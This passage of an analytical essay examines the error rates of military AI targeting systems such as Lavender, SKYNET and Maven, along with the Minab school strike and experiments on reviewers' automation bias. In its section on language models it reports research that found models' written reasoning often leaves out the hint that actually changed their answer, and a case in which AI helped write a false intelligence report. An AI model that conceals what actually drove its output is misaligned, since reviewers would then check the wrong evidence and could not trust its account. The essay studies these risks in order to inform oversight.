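|---|---|---|
| People or phones searched | 55 million | 2.3 million |
| Couriers or Hamas affiliates among them | 1,000 (assumed) | At least 33,300 |
| Base rate | 0.002% | At least 1.4% |
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Correct names | 500 | 33,300 |
| Wrong names | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 90% |

The false positive rates are nearly identical, but precision is 0.5% in Pakistan and 90% in Gaza. Almost all of the difference comes from the base rate, which is at least 800 times higher in Gaza. If the NSA searched Pakistan's phones with software that had Lavender's false positive rate and never missed a courier, it would still get about 90 wrong names for each courier. Software that missed half the couriers could reach 90% precision there only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in a million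 innocent people's phones.

An army therefore cannot test a system in one place and assume that its precision will be the same elsewhere. If the army moved software with Lavender's reported error rates to a region with a tenth as many members per resident, precision would drop from 90% to about 47%, even if those error rates stayed the same.

A false positive rate also depends on whom the developer counts. The 2.3 million people in Gaza include infants, whom no sensible system would nominate. Suppose a quarter of the residents are adult men and everyone wrongly nominated is one of them. The false positive rate among men who are not members is then about 0.7%, or one in 150. Counting the whole population makes the rate look about four times lower, although the risk to these men is the same.

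### How precise the 90% is

Suppose the intelligence staff who checked Lavender drew 300 names at random and found 270 correct. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one random sample to another, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. A version of the calculation that works better for percentages close to 100 gives 86% to 93%. If that range applied to all 37,000 names, between about 2,600 and 5,200 people would have been wrongly nominated.

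A sample of this size is a reasonable way to check a long list, and it leaves only modest uncertainty. But the interval covers only random variation in which names the staff drew, not mistakes by the staff or later changes to the threshold.

### Average and marginal precision

One officer told Abraham that the army had no "zero-error" policy and treated mistakes "statistically". He said that even if officers did not know that the machine was right about someone, they knew that "statistically it's fine". This reasoning applies an average to each person on the list. A list that is 90% correct overall usually includes people near the top who are almost certainly members and people near the bottom who may well not be.

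In an invented example, a population of 2.3 million includes 40,000 members. A system gives 30,000 people high scores, and 95% of them are members. Officers then lower the threshold twice.

| People on the list | Correct | Wrong | Precision of the whole list | Precision of the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 28,500 | 1,500 | 95% | 95% |
| 37,000 | 33,330 | 3,670 | 90% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 37,880 | 12,120 | 76% | 35% |

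The list of 37,000 names has a precision of 90%, but only about 69% of the last 7,000 names are correct. These 7,000 make up about a fifth of the list and contain more than half of its mistakes. The 69% is an average, so the people at the threshold are probably less likely than that to be members.

Marginal precision is the precision of the names that a lower threshold adds. An officer deciding whether to lower the threshold needs this figure, because the people with the highest scores would be on the list anyway. If the force requires 90% certainty, as it would with the earlier nine-to-one weights, the list of 37,000 appears to pass as a whole, but none of the last 7,000 names should be on it without other evidence. A random sample of the whole list will not reveal this, so the staff would have to sample the lowest scores separately.

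Lowering the threshold finds more members. In the example, the miss rate falls from 29% to 17% and then to 5%. But each step adds more innocent people per extra member found than the step before, because the members who are easy to recognise are already on the list. This ratio is much higher when members are rare. Ball told Grothoff and Porup that catching one more courier would mean accepting many thousands of additional false positives. If a lower threshold found another 100 of SKYNET's 1,000 couriers but raised the false positive rate from 0.18% to 1%, it would add about 450,000 innocent people's phones, or 4,500 for each extra courier.

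The marginal figure is also the relevant one for the days when, according to the officer called B., the army ran short of targets and lowered the threshold. If a force has already attacked the people with the highest scores, everyone it adds has a lower score, so the average for the whole war would overstate how likely each added person was to be a fighter.

Precision can fall even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose half the members die, flee or stop using phones, and the software scores everyone again with the same error rates. It would find about 16,650 members instead of 33,300 but would still produce about 3,700 wrong names, so its precision would drop from 90% to 82%. An army that relied on a check from the second week of a war could not detect this drop.

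### What counted as correct

Abraham's article describes the 90% in two ways. In one passage, it is the share of checked names that Lavender had correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas. In another, the remaining 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing, which implies that the other 90% were. The first description is broader, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. One source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without being paid, or who has left it, is a "Hamas operative", but both questions are about his ties to Hamas and not about whether he fights.

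Suppose that 60 of the 270 names marked correct in the sample belonged to people with some tie to Hamas but no role in fighting. Only 210 of the 300 would then be lawful targets, a precision of 70%. Across 37,000 names, the number of people wrongly nominated for attack would rise from 3,700 to 11,100, with no change to the software or its list. By the earlier formula, a force that attacked people drawn at random from this list would be treating killing a civilian as at most 2.3 times as bad as sparing a fighter.

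The checkers may also have made some of the same mistakes as the software. If a militant has passed his phone to another man, a checker who looks up the number will find years of calls to other militants and mark the name correct. To catch the mistake, somebody has to establish who has the phone now, for instance by recognising his voice.

The figure also excludes errors made after nomination, so a strike can kill only the target's family even when the system identified him correctly. According to Abraham's sources, the army sometimes bombed a house when the intended target was not there, because officers had not checked in real time whether he was home.

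### How often human analysts are wrong

Analysts working without software also nominate the wrong people, so supporters such as B. can reasonably ask critics to compare the software with those analysts and not with perfection. But no measured error rate for human analysts' nominations of people for attack appears to be public, and the figures that do exist measure other things.

The closest available figure for the precision of human selection comes from Iraq. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2004 ICRC report in which military intelligence officers estimated that 70 to 90% of the people in custody in Iraq were arrested by mistake. That would be a precision of 10 to 30%, far below the 90% reported for Lavender. But the officers' figure was not a count, and it concerned detention, for which the standard is lower than for an attack.

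*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined 216 terrorism investigations and found that in 15% of them, agents failed to make a watchlist nomination that FBI policy required. In 8% of the closed cases, agents never removed the person from the list, and in 72% they did not do so on time. The audit also examined 68,669 identities that the FBI had supplied and traced 35% of them to cases with no current terrorism designation. One former suspect stayed on the list for nearly five years after his case closed.

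The 15% and 35% figures measure failures to follow policy. The auditors did not try to establish who was really a terrorist, so the 15% is not a true miss rate and the 35% is not a share of innocent people. The audit does show that people leave old suspicions in databases, where software may later learn from them. It also led to changes, and Courthouse News reported that a later audit found no cases in which agents had failed to nominate a suspect.

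Casualty studies are even harder to compare with a score. CNA, a US military research organisation, reported in 2018 that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The figure is a share of casualties, not of attacks, so it doesn't show how often soldiers misidentified people. If 50 misidentifications caused half of the casualties, the human error rate would be 50% if soldiers had made 100 attacks, but 0.5% if they had made 10,000.

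Mother Jones (2015), reporting on military documents that The Intercept published, wrote that US drone strikes in north-eastern Afghanistan killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, only 35 of whom were intended targets. The total includes bystanders whom nobody had nominated, and the figures don't show whether the 35 were valid targets.

Software doesn't necessarily remove human error either. US strikes in Afghanistan hit a medical facility in 2015 and misidentified civilians in 2021. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) attributes both strikes partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. She argues that AI can multiply such mistakes by letting operators attack more targets.

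Software and analysts together could do better than either alone if they make different mistakes. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that he expected, or at least hoped, that human analysts made the final decisions about SKYNET's results. Suppose analysts review the 4,900 phones from the lower-rate example and approve 90% of the couriers but only 5% of the innocent people. They would approve 450 couriers and 220 others, and precision would rise from 10% to 67%. The improvement is so large because the analysts start with a base rate of 10% instead of one in 55,000. But if they see only the travel records that misled the software, they might approve half of the innocent people, and precision would reach only 17%.

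The number of nominations also matters. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army's list of people it could bomb in their homes had only a few dozen names in earlier wars. If analysts chose 50 names and got half wrong, they would wrongly nominate 25 people. Software that nominates 37,000 people and is right about 90% of them wrongly nominates 3,700. A supporter could answer that the software also finds 33,300 members, and that analysts who were wrong half the time would have to wrongly nominate 33,300 people to find as many.

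That answer assumes that the army would have compiled an equally long list by hand, which the officers considered impossible. Without the software, the list would more plausibly have been much shorter, with fewer fighters and far fewer civilians. RUSI judged that the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy. On these numbers, even a real gain in accuracy would not have offset the effect of nominating so many more people.

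## Maven and the larger targeting platforms

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, covers far more of the targeting cycle than Lavender reportedly does. It gathers data, marks possible targets, proposes weapons and passes on the order to strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

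Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone footage. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, and the Maven Smart System is the platform Palantir builds for it. CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users.

### From a drone camera to a commander

The Pentagon had more cameras than people to watch the footage. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

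Suppose an enemy crew parks a missile launcher beside a farm. Going by CSIS's description, the platform would handle it like this:

1. Drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents flow into one system. Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024.
2. A computer-vision model, which is software trained to recognise things in images, draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it.
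3. The platform shows the launcher on a map with other information about the area, including the positions of US forces and civilians.
4. An analyst checks the label and selects the launcher as a possible target.
5. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
6. An officer chooses an option, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

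Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The transfers wasted time, but each one gave someone a chance to notice a mistake. CSIS mentions no legal review in the Pentagon's demonstrations of these steps, although US doctrine requires one.

The labels in step 2 are often wrong. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures don't separate false positives from misses, and the models have probably improved since. But at those rates, an analyst who accepted every label would be less accurate than one who identified the objects without the software.

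The software's confidence may not help the analyst decide which labels to trust. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for missiles. When the camera angle changed, the program was badly calibrated: it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at 90%.

### Objects and people

Computer vision can find a person in a video, and CSIS lists counting people among the tasks that Maven can largely automate. But finding a person doesn't establish his name or any role in an armed group. To establish those, officers need the kinds of evidence that SKYNET and Lavender reportedly used, such as phone records and known contacts.

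Maven can bring some of this evidence together. According to Shabibi, its designers wanted it to track targets and analyse "pattern of life", meaning a person's routine movements. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the system for lists of targets by type. His examples are radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes and "senior commander".

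Lavender reportedly gave every resident of a territory a score, but neither CSIS nor Klare describes Maven doing this. If a person's name enters Maven from another agency's list, any mistake that agency made in listing him carries over. An accurate map of a phone's location can make the case against its owner look stronger, even though the location is no evidence that he is a fighter.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

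The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting team of about 20 people. The team reportedly performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

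The comparison measures how much targeting work a team could do with a given number of staff. It doesn't show how many targets the team identified correctly or how many civilians its strikes would have killed. An exercise also differs from a war, where the enemy hides and civilians move around. The two teams worked about 20 years apart, so better communications and ordinary computing may account for part of the gain.

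CSIS goes further and writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing "analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the Georgetown study's description of the ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions are much simpler than whether to kill someone, but 72 seconds would leave no time for the extra surveillance that could clear the phone repairer.

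### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance focused on the compound. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

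Shabibi identifies the passengers as three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It blew off the right arm of the third man, Barakat, and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

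If Manson is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a better vehicle detector would have produced the same alert. On Barakat's account, the error was treating the people inside as a threat. The software may still have contributed to the deaths, because the commander might not have known about the vehicle without it. With troops 300 metres away, he had reason to worry about an unknown vehicle, but Maven gave him no evidence about who was in it.

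### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi's November 2026 investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars looked for a pattern in Somalia, where, according to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the figures:

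| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

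The US changed its rules for strikes in Somalia before the software arrived. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", after which strikes increased sharply. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more.

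The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than Maven, at least at first. *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) gives Amnesty's count of 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, 47 in 2018, and 24 in the first two months of 2019. The rate barely changed when Maven was introduced, going from roughly 3.8 strikes a month to 3.9 in its first year, but then rose to 12 a month in early 2019. Maven could have contributed to that later rise, once its users had learned to work with it, but so could a decision to fight harder.

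The rise in deaths per strike is harder to interpret. Looser rules would probably cause such a rise, and so would software that misidentified people. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because samples of 64 and 153 strikes would differ by this much about one time in four even if the true share of strikes that harmed civilians had not changed.

The death counts are uncertain too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that the US military's Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. The 2026 study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, higher than the earlier minimum of 71 for the whole period, so Airwars must have found more cases or changed how it counts.

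Shabibi says that other factors contributed to the rise and that the role of AI is "nigh impossible" to establish, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that the military itself has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. The spokesperson was answering a question about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting.

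Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures don't support that claim, but they don't show that Maven made strikes deadlier either. Civilian deaths rose despite the software when the military carried out more strikes under weaker rules.

### The 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest known use. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They included more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air defence and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and other outlets documented damage to civilian sites.

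These are the targets that were struck, including some from files that were already years old, so the pace of the bombing doesn't show how fast Maven can find new targets.

Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Accounts of what Claude did differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Klare describes a combined system that can list targets, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists after reading damage reports.

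Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as creating a target. If Claude ranked sites already in a database, it influenced which ones officers considered first without creating any new targets. CSIS, citing press reports, says US forces also used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. In June 2026 the news agency AFP reported that a legal briefing showed Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI, had also helped guide strikes on Iran.

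Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said AI tools let officers sift huge amounts of data in seconds and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Centcom says people make the final decisions.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to US officials who spoke to reporters. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a death toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Bloomberg later counted at least 123 dead children. Just Security reports that after the first impact, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and that the second missile hit that room.

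The building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty found from satellite images that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building military. According to Just Security, Centcom officers reportedly used that data to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images or intelligence.

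An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of US reporting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

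Early accounts played down the role of AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cited sources who blamed people, and noted that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the old label unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones.

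In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, because AI was one of several causes. According to 凤凰网, some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

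The March and September accounts can both be right. People let the record go out of date, and others may then have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software flags 80 of them, 20 of the 920 unflagged records are out of date, or about 2%. If the software never checks dates, all 1,000 records go unflagged and 10% are out of date. Staff see no warning on an unflagged record in either case, so they can't tell from their screens whether the software is checking dates.

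Public reporting has not established that Maven or Claude selected the school. According to Klare, Centcom's preliminary assessment found that the site had gone onto an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part. It is also not publicly known whether anything in Maven could have warned the staff that the record was old.

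The official findings might answer some of this. Investigators gave them to Centcom in April, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defence Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the November elections. Hegseth had earlier alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks.

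The mistake at Minab was about a building, but an outdated membership record could cause the same kind of mistake about a person. The person would be harder to check because he can move house, unlike a building, which stays where satellites can photograph it.

### What a language model changes

Language models can write the case for selecting a target, whereas earlier targeting software produced a box, a score or a point on a map. CSIS describes Palantir tools that let Maven's users analyse documents they upload and build assistants that draw on military information. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite images, told her that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

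The phone repairer's records show a shared chat group, frequent changes of handset and a SIM card that was once in a fighter's phone. If an officer asks a language model to summarise the case for nominating him, it might write, "Subject provides communications support to the group and uses multiple devices to avoid surveillance." No record supports either claim. The model has inferred a function and a motive from three ambiguous facts, and his function determines whether he is a lawful target. A human analyst could write the same sentence, but a colleague could ask her why she thought so.

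The model can also invent facts. Language models learn to produce likely text, and a sentence that is likely to be written about suspected militants may be false about a particular one. In OpenAI's April 2025 tests, its o3 model gave false information in response to 33% of a set of questions about public figures. Newer models are much more capable, and a model working from a folder has documents to rely on. But a claim about an obscure man is harder for an officer to check than one about a celebrity. Even if each claim in a summary is 98% likely to be true, and the errors are independent, a summary with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

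Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as metadata that contained it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Similarly, a model might recommend the repairer because an earlier note said that a commander suspected him, but give his handsets as the reason, which would lead a reviewer to examine the wrong evidence.

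These were general tests of models that are now old, and no test of language models writing real target nominations appears to be public. In the closest known case, CNN reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that US special operations staff had used AI to help write an intelligence report that falsely said a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The military had planes in the air for an operation to intercept the ship before further checks showed the report was wrong.

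Language models could also prevent mistakes. A model that could read every relevant database might have found the 2019 note about the school and shown it to the officer preparing the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI to check intelligence is safer than using it to write the case for an attack, because a false warning wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a false accusation can get someone killed. Such checks help only if the model can reach the right records and the staff know what it has not checked.

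When a model writes the case, somebody still has to check each claim against its source, which uses up some of the time the model saved. At one minute per claim, checking 1,000 summaries of 20 claims each would take 333 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each member of a team of 20.

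## Human review and automation bias

The Israeli and US militaries both say that humans make the final decision, but how much this protects people depends on how many wrong nominations those humans reject.

### What review can add

Let p be the precision of a list before review, and let d be the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. If they pass every right nomination, then

**precision after review = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]**

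The numerator is the right names, and the denominator adds the wrong names that get through. Here is the result for the 37,000 names and 90% precision that officers reported for Lavender:

| Share of wrong names caught | Precision after review | Wrong names left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3,700 |
| One in ten | 91% | 3,330 |
| Half | 95% | 1,850 |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 370 |

The less accurate a list is, the larger the share of its errors reviewers must catch to bring it to a given accuracy. In the earlier example of a falling threshold, only 69% of the last 7,000 names were right, and reviewers would have to catch 75% of the wrong ones for 90% of the remaining names to be right. In the phone repairer's town, where about 25% of the nominated people were valid targets, they would have to catch 96% of the wrong ones to reach the same 90%.

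Real reviewers also reject some correct nominations. If they reject a share r of them, the formula becomes p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]. When they reject the same share of correct and wrong nominations (r = d), precision doesn't change. Reviewers who strike out a tenth of the names at random make the list shorter but no more accurate. A military that announces how many nominations its reviewers rejected has therefore not shown that the review works.

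One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds reviewing each name. At that pace, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours. Twenty reviewers working ten-hour days would finish in about one day at the faster pace and in six months at the slower one. If the list were 90% accurate and the hour-long reviews caught half of the wrong names, the force would spend 20 hours of work for each person it removed from the list. That is little time to spend to save a life, but a commander who believes the list is already that accurate may not want to spend it.

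### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Reviewers often see only the evidence that led the software to make a mistake. The evidence in the phone repairer's folder is all accurate, so a reviewer who checks it carefully will approve the nomination unless the reviewer also learns that the man repairs phones for a living.

A reviewer may also check only one attribute. Suppose 90% of nominations are correct, and women use a tenth of the wrongly nominated phones. A reviewer who listens only for a woman's voice catches a tenth of the mistakes, which raises precision to only 91%.

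Mistakes are harder to notice when they are rare. On a list that is 90% right, a reviewer who approves everything is right nine times out of ten and may never learn about the tenth case. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people failed to catch mistakes more often when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore lower the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch.

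Fatigue may make reviewers more confident in their mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a 2025 study of people looking for undersea threats, found that fatigue increased participants' confidence in their false alarms. When participants were alert, software that pointed out possible targets did not improve their detection or classification.

Outside the military, officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagreed with the program only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement may be partly justified, because it also covers prisoners rated low-risk, and the program may have been right about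 most of them. But the program does not show officials the 18% figure, so they can't take it into account.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

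Following software over one's own judgement isn't always a bias. Suppose half of the people under review are fighters, a reviewer classifies 70% of them correctly, the software classifies 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the software is right 79% of the time (0.27 / 0.34), so a reviewer who had to pick one answer should pick the software's. But 79% is below the 90% certainty that the earlier nine-to-one weights require for an attack, so the disagreement is a reason to gather more evidence first.

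### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the most direct test of these tendencies in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who volunteered from a compulsory course for a tiny amount of credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

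Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

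The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, from a regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

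The regression gives higher rates of following wrong advice than 3.9% and 9.0% because it uses only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. The lower figures are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The advice was wrong about half of the time, so leaving out the other trials roughly doubles the rates. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Its rates are more useful for judging a reviewer because they measure how often people follow the advice when it is wrong.

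Kahn and colleagues call the 45% figures algorithm aversion and conclude that participants rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. That conclusion is doubtful. The advice was right in about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with right advice. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so most of those who "rejected" right advice had probably already given the same answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

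The difference between cadets and the public is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remains after the regression adjusts for this. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain it but say they cannot prove this. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. A good reviewer should respond to test results, but can do so only if shown them.

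The experiment, in which cadets identified aircraft, is still far from a real nomination, in which intelligence analysts identify members of an armed group and may have a quota of targets. The design also could not detect errors of omission. Some US staff may have made such an error before the Minab school strike if they expected Maven to flag outdated records.

### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 135 and 423 people, in which participants deferred to a robot much more when they could no longer check the evidence. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again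 without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After hearing the robot's opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Participants reversed their answers in 65.1% of their disagreements with that machine.

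These rates look far higher than the cadets' partly because they count only disagreements. The tasks also differed. A cadet could look at the aircraft again, but Holbrook's participants had only a memory, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. They also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Deferring to a better judge is reasonable, but they were wrong to believe without evidence that the robot was one. An officer reviewing a nominated man is in a similar position if he can't observe the man's role and never learns whether the last person he approved was a fighter.

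Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not test military staff. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that the people in the picture were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies, which is mildly reassuring.

A newer experiment used a task closer to picking a person from a list. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a criminal with three faces that software had supposedly found. None of the three was the criminal. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but they were no more likely to identify it as his.

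In the other task, the researchers randomly attached a short background to each face. The man described as having similar past convictions received 51.2% of the mistaken identifications, about twice as many as either of the others. A suggestive sentence in a folder may influence reviewers more than a score does, which is a worry when a language model writes the folder. However, the two tasks are hard to compare because the faces in the first were white and those in the second were black.

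People may resist a machine's advice when it concerns morality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. Their comments are weaker evidence than the behavioural experiments, since people do not always notice what influenced them. A reviewer could also reject a machine's moral advice but still accept its factual claim that a man is a fighter, after which the decision may seem easy.

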